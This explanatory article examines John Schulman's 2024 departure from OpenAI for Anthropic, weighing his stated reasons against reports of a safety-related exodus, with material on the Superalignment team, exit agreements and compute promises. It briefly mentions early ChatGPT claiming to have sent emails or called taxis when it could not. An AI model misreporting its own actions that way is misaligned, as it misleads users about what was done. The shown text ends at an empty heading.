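# John Schulman's 2024 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and the dispute over why he left

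## Schulman's role at OpenAI and what was said when he left

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher and one of the eleven founders of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He worked there for almost nine years. In May 2024 he took charge of its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become very capable. On 5 August 2024 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Six months later he moved to a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief (Fortune, 2025).

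Schulman said publicly that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic to do hands-on alignment work, and not because he lacked support. People have since argued about how much to rely on that statement, because he was one of many senior people who left OpenAI that year. Some think they left mainly because they judged that the company was neglecting safety (the exodus reading), while others attribute the departures mostly to ordinary career moves, rival offers and internal politics (the turnover reading).

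### From reinforcement learning to ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company and listed Schulman among its founding members (OpenAI, 2015). He was then close to finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a profile by the university's Kara Manke. His field was reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. He is the lead author of two widely used methods in the field. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits how far each training step can shift a program's behaviour, so that one bad step does not ruin it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) gives much the same protection with simpler calculations, and OpenAI later used it in training ChatGPT.

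Manke credits Schulman with leading the team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman described how it came about to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. OpenAI already had models that followed written instructions, and Schulman had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of web browsing. People who ask questions want to ask follow-ups, so his group decided to make the next version conversational. They built it during 2022 on top of the model GPT-3.5. Chat turned out to be an easier target than "complete this text helpfully" because the people labelling the training data already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk.

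This work is called post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which developers tune it to follow instructions and behave as wanted. For example, Schulman described how early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. His team wrote a small set of examples (he remembered about 30) in which the model explained that it lacked such an ability, and the correction carried over to abilities that the examples never mentioned. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. By 2024 Schulman was co-leading post-training at OpenAI.

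### The Superalignment team and what he took over

Post-training is a kind of alignment work, since its purpose is to make a model do what people want. But its methods might not work on a system much smarter than its trainers, and OpenAI had created a separate group to work on that problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that learning from human feedback relies on people being able to judge a model's output, which they will not be able to do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. The company therefore expected its existing techniques to fail on such systems.

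Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problem, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To check whether they could trust it, they planned to have AI help people evaluate other AI, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

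The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and Leike sharply criticized the company in public as he left. On 17 May OpenAI confirmed that the team would no longer be separate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. OpenAI also said this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), which would put its start before the two leaders resigned.

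Schulman took over the alignment work, though accounts differ on his title. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, summarising Bloomberg's 17 May reporting, calls him scientific lead for alignment. Eleven days later, OpenAI (2024) listed him as "Head of Alignment Science", and a spokesperson told CIO Dive that this was an "expanded role". These are probably two names for one job. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI would coordinate the work within research because it thought this structure was better for long-term safety. OpenAI expected its investment to grow, the spokesperson said.

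Schulman's job was narrower than some later coverage implied. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) describes him as overseeing the company's AI safety efforts, but OpenAI's list from May has Aleksander Madry as head of preparedness and Lilian Weng as head of safety systems.

That list comes from the announcement of a new Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Schulman, Madry and Weng. Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Schulman announced his departure three weeks before that period ended on 26 August. OpenAI later turned the committee into an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security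 practices*.

Schulman led alignment research at OpenAI for 80 days, counting from Bloomberg's report on 17 May, before he announced on 5 August that he was leaving.

### What he thought about AGI in May 2024

The Patel interview is the best record of how Schulman saw the risks at about the time he took the job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* that it was recorded before Schulman was appointed, so he did not give it with the job in mind.

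Much of the conversation concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people do. Models at the time lost coherence on long tasks. Patel asked what else would prevent AGI once they could stay coherent for longer, and Schulman expected other weaknesses but could not say exactly which. Patel suggested that OpenAI should therefore be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable.

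Schulman said that if AGI came much sooner than expected, developers might want to slow training and deployment a little until they were fairly sure they could handle it safely. That could mean not training the next, smarter version, isolating the system during training, or limiting the scale of its release. "Our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways," he said.

Schulman was less definite about timing than later reports suggested. Patel had asked him to suppose that AGI arrived the following year. Schulman did not think it would, and said it "could be two or three years instead". The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* reported this as a belief that AGI could arrive within two to three years, which is close, but he was adjusting Patel's hypothetical. The only estimate Patel asked him for directly was his median date for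 AI replacing his own job, which he put at "maybe five years".

He also thought that no company could be careful alone, because without agreed limits on training or deployment, each developer would try to stay ahead and might compromise on safety. He thought an agreement was possible because so few organisations could afford to train the largest models, though he was unsure how long it would hold. When Patel pressed him on what everyone would be waiting for during a pause, Schulman said he did not have a good answer.

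Schulman hoped companies would keep releasing systems slightly better than the last, with safety improving in step with capability and everyone able to slow down if things started to look frightening. In case capability jumped suddenly, he wanted several layers of protection: a model that behaves well and resists misuse, tests in simulated settings harsher than the real one, and close monitoring after release. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions in companies even if AI could run them. If firms without people in charge began to outcompete the rest, he thought regulation would have to ban the practice, though he conceded that getting every country or every model provider to agree would be hard.

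Schulman was less worried in other answers. Training on human feedback felt "very safe" to him because the model's only goal is to produce text that people approve of. He was not yet worried about training models on long tasks, because at that point they could hardly do anything coherent. He also doubted that a model asked to write an app would first try to take over the world, a version of the old worry that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power. He allowed that this worry applied more to an open-ended order such as "make money."

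Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI on safety, thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about lacking one than most people in similar positions. He found Schulman's answer about power-seeking worrying and the proposed slowdowns much too small. He still called Schulman the best case for the role, given what had happened at the company. The transcript supports the main points of both his praise and his criticism. Schulman, a senior OpenAI researcher, publicly raised the idea of slowing down, and of pausing by agreement with competitors, but had not worked out what should come next.

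### The departure note

On Monday 5 August 2024, Schulman posted on X the message he had sent to his colleagues (some copies are dated 6 August, the date in UTC). The forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces its opening paragraph, which contains nearly everything people later argued over.

Schulman wrote that the decision to leave was "difficult". He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and to begin a new chapter in which he could "return to hands-on technical work". The second reason was as much about how he spent his days as about what he worked on. By then he was leading a research effort and sat on a committee, and "return" implies that he felt he had moved away from doing research himself.

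Schulman wrote that he chose Anthropic because he expected to gain "new perspectives" there and work with people "deeply engaged" with the questions that interested him most. He didn't name anyone in that passage, but Leike had been at Anthropic since late May.

Schulman then wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," and added that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area." Both statements concern support for alignment research, not how OpenAI decided when a product was safe to release or how it treated staff who raised concerns. He closed the paragraph by calling the decision "a personal one", based on how he wanted to spend the next phase of his career.

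The rest of the note was warm towards the people he was leaving. The Decoder quotes his pride in "building an unusual and unprecedented company with a public benefit mission" and notes that OpenAI was the only company he had ever worked for. He was confident that OpenAI and his former teams would "continue to thrive without me". Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) also quotes this line in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. Wccftech's *OpenAI Loses Another Founder to Amazon Backed Anthropic* quotes him as adding that post-training "is in good hands and has a deep bench of amazing ...".

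### The replies

Altman replied on X, in a post that TechRound quotes at length. He thanked Schulman, called him "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society" and a great friend, and promised to make him proud of the company. Altman recalled that when they first met, in a Berkeley cafe in 2015, Schulman said it seemed ridiculous to be talking about AGI at that point, then explained why it was still reasonable and important to do so. Altman wrote that Schulman laid out "a significant fraction of what became OpenAI's initial strategy" in about 15 minutes, and that the two then chatted awkwardly for another 45.

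Altman gave Schulman generous credit in his reply, even though Schulman was leaving for a competitor. He did not discuss safety, and he neither repeated nor disputed what Schulman had written about OpenAI's support for alignment research. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by ARY News, also praised Schulman's "passion and hard work" and the foundation he had laid.

On the day Schulman announced his departure, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another cofounder, said he was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year. Reports of the departure of Peter Deng, a product executive, were already circulating. After Schulman left, three of the eleven founders remained: Altman, Brockman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba.

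Leike had announced his own move to Anthropic on 28 May, the day OpenAI gave Schulman his seat on the safety committee. NBC DFW reported that Leike replied to Schulman's note, "Very excited to be working together again!"

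## The case for taking his stated reasons at face value

The simplest explanation of Schulman's move is the one he gave. If it is true, the person running OpenAI's alignment research did not leave in 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety, and he is a counterexample to the view that the departures were an exodus over safety.

### What he volunteered

Schulman raised the question of OpenAI's support for alignment himself, when he could have just thanked his colleagues and named his next employer. He denied that a lack of support was why he was leaving, and he praised the company's leaders. The note's first readers included the people he had been leading, who were well placed to know if this was false. He was also about to work with Leike, who knew from experience what running alignment at OpenAI was like.

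Schulman's praise for OpenAI's leaders is weaker evidence than his denial, because people leaving a company often praise it to stay on good terms. Sutskever had helped lead the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, yet in his farewell the following May he endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever may have meant it, since he had publicly regretted his part in the firing. Schulman was also gracious about Anthropic when he left it, six months after leaving OpenAI.

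Schulman's denial was more specific than anything in Sutskever's farewell, and harder to attribute to good manners. But he had a reason to include it even if he had some reservations. Leike had made his complaints eleven weeks earlier. If Schulman, his successor, had left for the same rival without addressing them, many readers would have assumed he agreed with Leike, and that would have hurt the team he was leaving. The denial is therefore hard to reconcile with a serious grievance about resources for alignment, but he may still have had milder ones.

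Schulman also took the risk from AGI seriously, so he had reason to care whether OpenAI was paying for safety work. He was willing to slow down, or even pause, if AGI came early. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* contrasts this with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, who had attributed the May resignations to a group with a "distorted view of reality" that had talked itself into ever more extreme beliefs.

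### The comparison with Jan Leike

Unlike Schulman, Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he left the same job. On 17 May 2024, a few days after resigning, he explained why in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

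Leike also complained that his team had lost priority and could not get the computing power and other resources it needed for "crucial" work, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. He ended by telling the remaining staff that he believed they could change the culture and that he was counting on them.

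Leike's example shows that a senior person could resign, criticise OpenAI in public and have a job at Anthropic within two weeks. As a cofounder, Schulman had at least as much standing, and journalists covering the company would have reported a complaint from him. Instead, he wrote the opposite of what Leike had written about OpenAI's support for alignment research.

But Leike's candour is a limited guide to what Schulman would have done. Schulman had spent almost nine years at OpenAI and Altman called him a great friend, so he had more personal reasons to be discreet. OpenAI's exit terms had also threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, which is a reason for caution about every friendly farewell from this period.

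The two men's statements could also both be true. Leike was describing the years up to May 2024. Schulman took over just after Leike had embarrassed the company, when OpenAI was promising to invest more in the work. Its leaders could have kept the old team short of computing power and then been more generous with the new arrangement. Schulman's narrow denial also didn't address Leike's best-known complaint, which was about safety culture and processes across the company. At most, Schulman contradicted Leike about resources, and his direct experience in the job covered only one summer.

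Schulman could have been sincere when he called the leaders committed, even though they had only recently dissolved the Superalignment team. About two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes of The Information wrote that several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had told him that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could set safety researchers against everyone else. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Schulman came from the wider research organisation that absorbed the team, so he could well have believed that alignment belonged there.

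### Why he could not do the work at OpenAI

Many researchers who become managers later want to do research again, and Schulman had made his name by inventing algorithms. Brockman made a similar change a few months later. When he returned from his sabbatical, he told staff he was working with Altman on a new role that would let him focus on "significant technical challenges", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three-month break*.

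Brockman, however, found that role inside OpenAI. If the company could rearrange its president's job, it could presumably have let Schulman hand off his management duties and go back to alignment research. A wish for hands-on work explains why he would give up running the team, but not why he would leave the company.

The note's other reasons, new perspectives and engaged colleagues, explain why he left OpenAI instead of changing roles there. A different role at the only company he had ever worked for would have done little to broaden his perspective. According to The Verge's *Another OpenAI co-founder departs*, he was to work closely with Leike at Anthropic, which he could no longer do at OpenAI. These reasons answer the objection well without assuming a hidden complaint.

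It does, however, tie his choice to the earlier departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 after losing confidence in the company, told Fortune (2024) that August that, by his rough estimate, only about 16 of the 30 or so people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. The number working on AI safety issues more broadly was larger, and Fortune (2024) had put it at "many dozens" in May. But if Schulman wanted colleagues absorbed in the hardest alignment problems, part of Anthropic's appeal was people like Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest. So even if Schulman's motive was entirely personal, other people's protests could have contributed to his move.

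### Where he stood in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Under pressure from employees and investors, the board reinstated him within days. Many observers saw the crisis partly as a fight over safety, so the side a person took might indicate how much they trusted Altman.

The Verge described Schulman as "another OpenAI co-founder who sided with Altman" in *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is officially leaving*, published on 14 May 2024. If that is right, he had no history of opposing the chief executive, which would make a sudden protest that August more surprising. But the claim takes up half a sentence in a story about someone else, written six months after the events, and The Verge gave no source for it. The outlet repeated the claim three days later, again without details.

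Even if the claim is accurate, we can infer little about Schulman from it, because almost everyone at OpenAI took Altman's side. By 20 November nearly all of the staff, which PBS put at 770 people, had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate him, The Verge reported in *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Sutskever also signed it after changing his mind about the firing. In a message to staff that OpenAI published when Altman returned, he thanked his leadership team by first name, including a "Jan" and a "John", probably Leike and Schulman. Less than six months later, Leike was publicly attacking the company's priorities.

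Anyone who backed Altman in 2023 also had time to reconsider. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in May 2024 that he had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about the company's safety processes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. The Verge's report makes it unlikely that Schulman was a long-standing opponent of Altman, but it is poor evidence of what he thought by August.

### How unusual his departure was

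Supporters of the turnover reading can point out that founders had been leaving OpenAI since its early years. Seven of the eleven had left before Schulman, most of them for other ventures, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (July 2024).

The dates weaken this argument, because the eight founders who left over almost nine years did not leave at a steady rate, and hardly any left in the middle of that period. In the list compiled by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Andrej Karpathy left in 2017, and Durk Kingma and Elon Musk (who quit the board) in 2018. Pamela Vagata seems to have stayed for less than a year. Karpathy came back in 2023, but for just under a year. The other five founders all stayed from 2018 until May 2024, when Sutskever resigned, and Schulman followed him 12 weeks later.

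Company-wide figures also do little to support ordinary turnover as an explanation. About a week after Murati announced her exit in September 2024, Sherwood News reported that overall turnover at OpenAI was "shockingly low", despite upheaval among its leaders. The same article said that half of the AI safety research team had left that year. If few people were leaving OpenAI overall, ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for losing so many from one field, though it could still explain any one of those departures.

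The two exits that journalists reported alongside Schulman's fit the turnover reading better. Deng, the product executive, had joined from the technology industry in 2023, and Neowin's *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave* describes his reasons as unknown. Brockman wrote that his sabbatical was his first chance to relax since cofounding the company, and added that "we still have a safe AGI to build". He had quit in protest when the board fired Altman, so he was unlikely to be protesting against Altman's leadership. OpenAI confirmed his return on 12 November 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), about seven weeks before his sabbatical was due to end.

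Headlines about an "exodus" in August 2024 grouped Schulman, a researcher changing employers, with Deng, a product executive who had given no public reason for leaving, and Brockman, the company's president, who was on leave. On this evidence, neither Deng nor Brockman should be counted as protesting over safety. That is a good reason to distrust the headlines, but it doesn't show why Schulman left.

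### What a single sincere case can refute

If Schulman meant every word of the note, then not everyone who left OpenAI's safety work in 2024 did so in protest. Nobody could then infer a safety researcher's motive simply from a move from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, because Schulman would have made the same move for other reasons.

Schulman's stated reasons could be sincere even if many of OpenAI's safety staff left in protest. Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 people had gone. If Schulman was one of them and his note was sincere, that still leaves about 13 possible protesters. Leike and Kokotajlo had both already said publicly that they had lost faith in the company's direction. Kokotajlo did not describe the departures as coordinated, so there is no reason to expect everyone to have left for the same reason. His count also does not prove that the others left in protest, since it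 covers only how many people left.

Schulman's praise for OpenAI's leaders is evidence about the company's support for alignment research as well as his motives. He was well placed to judge that support, and so was Leike, who had led alignment at OpenAI for longer.

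## The case for counting him in a safety exodus

People who speak of a safety exodus from OpenAI often conflate three claims: that the company lost many of its safety staff in 2024, that those people left because of how it handled safety, and that all of them left for that reason. Schulman's note, if sincere, contradicts only the third. The note may also be incomplete, because the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that he had grievances it did not mention.

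### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known figure for the losses comes from Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, who estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the estimate on 26 August. AGI safety here means research on keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, so the figure leaves out people who worked only on the safety of current products. Goldman named ten of those who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and seven less prominent researchers.

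Kokotajlo quit in April, before any of those ten, so he made his count from outside the company, although he still had friends doing this work at OpenAI. In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" about the risks, but it did not address the number.

If 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left, OpenAI had lost 47% of the group. Excluding Schulman from both numbers, on the assumption that he left for other reasons, gives 13 of 29, or 45%. That difference is smaller than the likely error in the estimate, since one more person staying would have changed the result by more. Schulman may not have been among the 30 anyway, because he took over alignment only after Kokotajlo had quit. His motive therefore makes almost no difference to the claim that OpenAI lost many of its AGI safety staff, and the count is not evidence of his motive.

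Later articles made the loss sound broader than Kokotajlo's estimate. A month later, Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that half the company's "AI safety staff" had left. That describes a wider group, since it would include people working on the safety of current products. If that group had 60 people, for example, 14 departures would be 23% of it.

### Why the others left

Kokotajlo told Goldman he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". He could not speak to everyone's reasons, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

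Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made a similar complaint about publishing when he left that October. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage objected to increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. This is useful support for Kokotajlo because Brundage made the complaint under his own name after more than six years at the company. But Brundage also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he did not work in the industry. OpenAI was also disbanding his team, and Meyer suggests that losing his economics researchers to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage still encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously.

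Other departures had little to do with AGI. Meyer also describes Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August 2024 because he thought OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good. The Decoder, summarising a Vox report, listed seven people working on AGI safety who had left since November 2023, but OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

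That list and Goldman's together give 15 names, close to the 14 departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply. His count may well include the two people who were dismissed. If so, the claim that everyone he counted left over safety is false, whether or not Schulman was sincere about his reasons for leaving.

The claim that most of them left over safety is harder to settle. Leike and Kokotajlo publicly said they did. William Saunders, another of the seven, joined Kokotajlo that August in a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith", which suggests that Saunders had also lost trust in the company. For many of the others, the main evidence is Kokotajlo's suspicion. He knew them and their work, so his opinion has some value, but he was also a committed critic of OpenAI and might have been inclined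 to assume they agreed with him.

Meyer writes that Schulman and Sutskever both left "to boost their focus on safe AI", and that many of the year's senior departures were "either explicitly or likely related" to OpenAI's changing stance on safety. Schulman gave a similar reason for his own move. But he could have wanted to spend more time on alignment without thinking that OpenAI neglected it, and Meyer offers no further evidence that he thought it did.

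Altman later made a remark that seems to support counting Schulman in the exodus. In a 2026 New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, he said, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes a slightly different wording and presents it as his explanation of why so many safety researchers left. The passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* is less clear-cut, because Altman insisted in it that safety was still a priority for him. When the reporters pressed him for specifics, though, he said only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

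Altman's remark makes it easier to believe that safety researchers felt out of place at his company. But he made it almost two years after Schulman left, and it concerns his outlook more than his spending. A chief executive can pay for alignment research without sharing the worries of the people who do it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said in response to the profile that the alignment team, which he belonged to, was among the largest research programmes at the company and had some of the most computing power. If that was also true in the summer of 2024, Schulman could have been right about the funding and still have found Altman's attitude discouraging.

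### The Wall Street Journal's account

The strongest evidence that Schulman himself was discontented is a Wall Street Journal article of 27 September 2024. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarises the article under its original headline. According to that summary, the Journal reported that more than 20 researchers and executives had left OpenAI that year, and described growing tension between the company's original non-profit mission and its new focus on profit.

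According to the technology site Beebom, the Journal reported that Schulman was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, and frustrated by internal conflicts and the company's departure from its original mission. Beebom says the Journal drew on several current and former employees, but it doesn't say which of them described Schulman's feelings, and it doesn't quote Schulman himself. The account is therefore second-hand. His colleagues could have known his private views well, or they could have assumed he shared their complaints.

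Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return in November 2023. Windows Central reports that Brockman and Murati visited him at home with letters from his colleagues, and that Altman also went to see him. According to Beebom, Sutskever indicated he might come back, and then Brockman told him OpenAI was withdrawing the offer.

Schulman's disappointment about this could have been personal, since he had worked with Sutskever from the company's beginning, but it could also have been about safety. Sources cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence inside OpenAI to get it computing power. Anyone who cared about alignment research therefore had a practical reason to want Sutskever back.

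The frustration with internal conflict fits the turnover reading better. The newsletter Transformer quotes the Journal's description of "chaos and infighting among executives" and cites a report by The Information that burnout and "turf wars" contributed to that September's departures. By that account, Altman avoided difficult decisions and left Murati to deal with them. People leave badly run companies in every industry, and a researcher who wanted to return to technical work would have had good reason to get away from the politics.

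Of the grievances, concern about the original mission best fits a safety exodus, but it may not have been about safety. Employees told the Journal that OpenAI now put shipping profitable products ahead of research. Schulman might have disliked that because he thought it made AI more dangerous, or because he preferred working in a research lab. Beebom's summary does not specify which.

The Journal also reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety and worked 20-hour days to finish, because Altman wanted to release it before Google's annual developer conference. After the launch, further checks found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness. Schulman was co-leading post-training at the time and probably knew how rushed the testing was, but Beebom does not connect the rush with his decision to leave.

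Beebom reports that OpenAI maintained GPT-4o was safe to release. Transformer reports that Altman also denied that the company's planned restructuring caused the September departures of Murati and two other executives. Neither response addresses the claims about Schulman.

The Journal's account and Schulman's note can both be true. He denied one cause, a lack of support for alignment research, and none of the three reported grievances is about that. He could have been satisfied with his budget while disliking the infighting, missing Sutskever and worrying about where the company was going. His statement that the decision was personal also leaves room for this, since people often leave a job both because another one attracts them and because something is wrong with the one they have.

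Still, nobody reading the note would have guessed that he was unhappy. Either he left out some of his reasons or the Journal's sources were mistaken about him. The two accounts are compatible, so the note can't be used to refute the Journal's report, but that report still rests on unnamed people describing his state of mind.

### The promised computing power

Schulman's praise for OpenAI's investment in alignment is harder to reconcile with what happened to the Superalignment team. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it over four years.

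The team instead got a much smaller share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, whose startup Schulman would later join, was among those involved in the decisions. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. All of the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

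The promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the most generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise after ten months, but it then dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

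Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that made money. The 1% to 2% is not strictly comparable with the promised 20%, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is still well short of 20% and slightly below the 5% a year that one reading of the promise allowed.

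All of this happened before Schulman took over, so it does not contradict his praise if he meant only the summer of 2024. But he wrote that the leaders "have been very committed", which seems to cover a longer period. He may have been defining alignment broadly enough to include his own post-training work, which OpenAI needed for its products and had good reason to fund. If so, he could have praised the company's investment sincerely even though the people working on much more capable future systems were short of resources. If he meant that OpenAI had treated the Superalignment team well, he was contradicting Leike and all six of Kahn's sources, and their more detailed account deserves more weight.

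### How free he was to criticise OpenAI

Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained one of OpenAI's exit agreements, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her description of it. Its non-disparagement provision forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Employees who broke the terms or refused to sign risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. Business Insider reports that this language had been standard since 2019 and that some people had only seven days to sign.

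Kokotajlo refused to sign, and expected this to cost him shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. He was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined. After Vox published its findings, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

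OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism and said it would remove the ban from future exit paperwork. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

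Schulman announced his departure 74 days later. Under the new policy's standard paperwork, he should no longer have risked his shares by criticising OpenAI. As a cofounder, he might have negotiated a separate agreement, but none of these reports describes one or gives the size of his stake.

He may still have had a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation, since a founder who had been there almost nine years probably kept shares. OpenAI was about to raise $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and a public complaint from its head of alignment could have unsettled investors. He also had friends there, including Altman, and a team whose work he presumably wanted to succeed.

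These pressures could explain why he would keep quiet about infighting, Sutskever or the company's mission, the subjects the Journal says he was unhappy about. They explain less well why he praised its support for alignment research, because the old agreements threatened people who criticised OpenAI but did not require anyone to compliment it.

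## His move to Thinking Machines Lab and what it shows

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about five months. The Information first reported his departure, and Anthropic confirmed it late on Wednesday 5 February 2025. (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Leaves Rival Firm Anthropic* (2025) is dated 6 February because it was already past midnight in UTC.) Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said they were "sad to see John go" but fully supported "his decision to pursue new opportunities" (Meenaktshi and Dey, *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic*).

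Schulman then posted that he had left Anthropic "last week", probably at the end of January. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, the forum post that had reproduced his OpenAI departure note, later added this message. He wrote that leaving "wasn't easy" because he had enjoyed the "stimulating research environment" and the people he worked with, but he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario and others", presumably Kaplan, Leike and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and promised more details in the coming weeks.

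On 6 February, Goldman (2025) reported the move in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, citing two anonymous sources who had learned of it in conversations with people involved. The startup had not announced a name or a clear product, though Murati had already hired people from OpenAI, Character AI and Google DeepMind. Murati's company declined to comment, Schulman did not answer an email, and Goldman wrote that it was unclear why he had left Anthropic so soon. Murati launched the company later that month as Thinking Machines Lab, and Schulman is its chief scientist.

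He gave no safety reason for this exit either. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end* first reported that he had not explained it, then added his post, which explained little more. In February 2025 he said only that something else had attracted him, whereas in August 2024 he had named the subject he wanted to work on. He also didn't defend Anthropic's commitment to safety as he had defended OpenAI's, but this time no predecessor had made a public complaint for him to answer.

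### His work since

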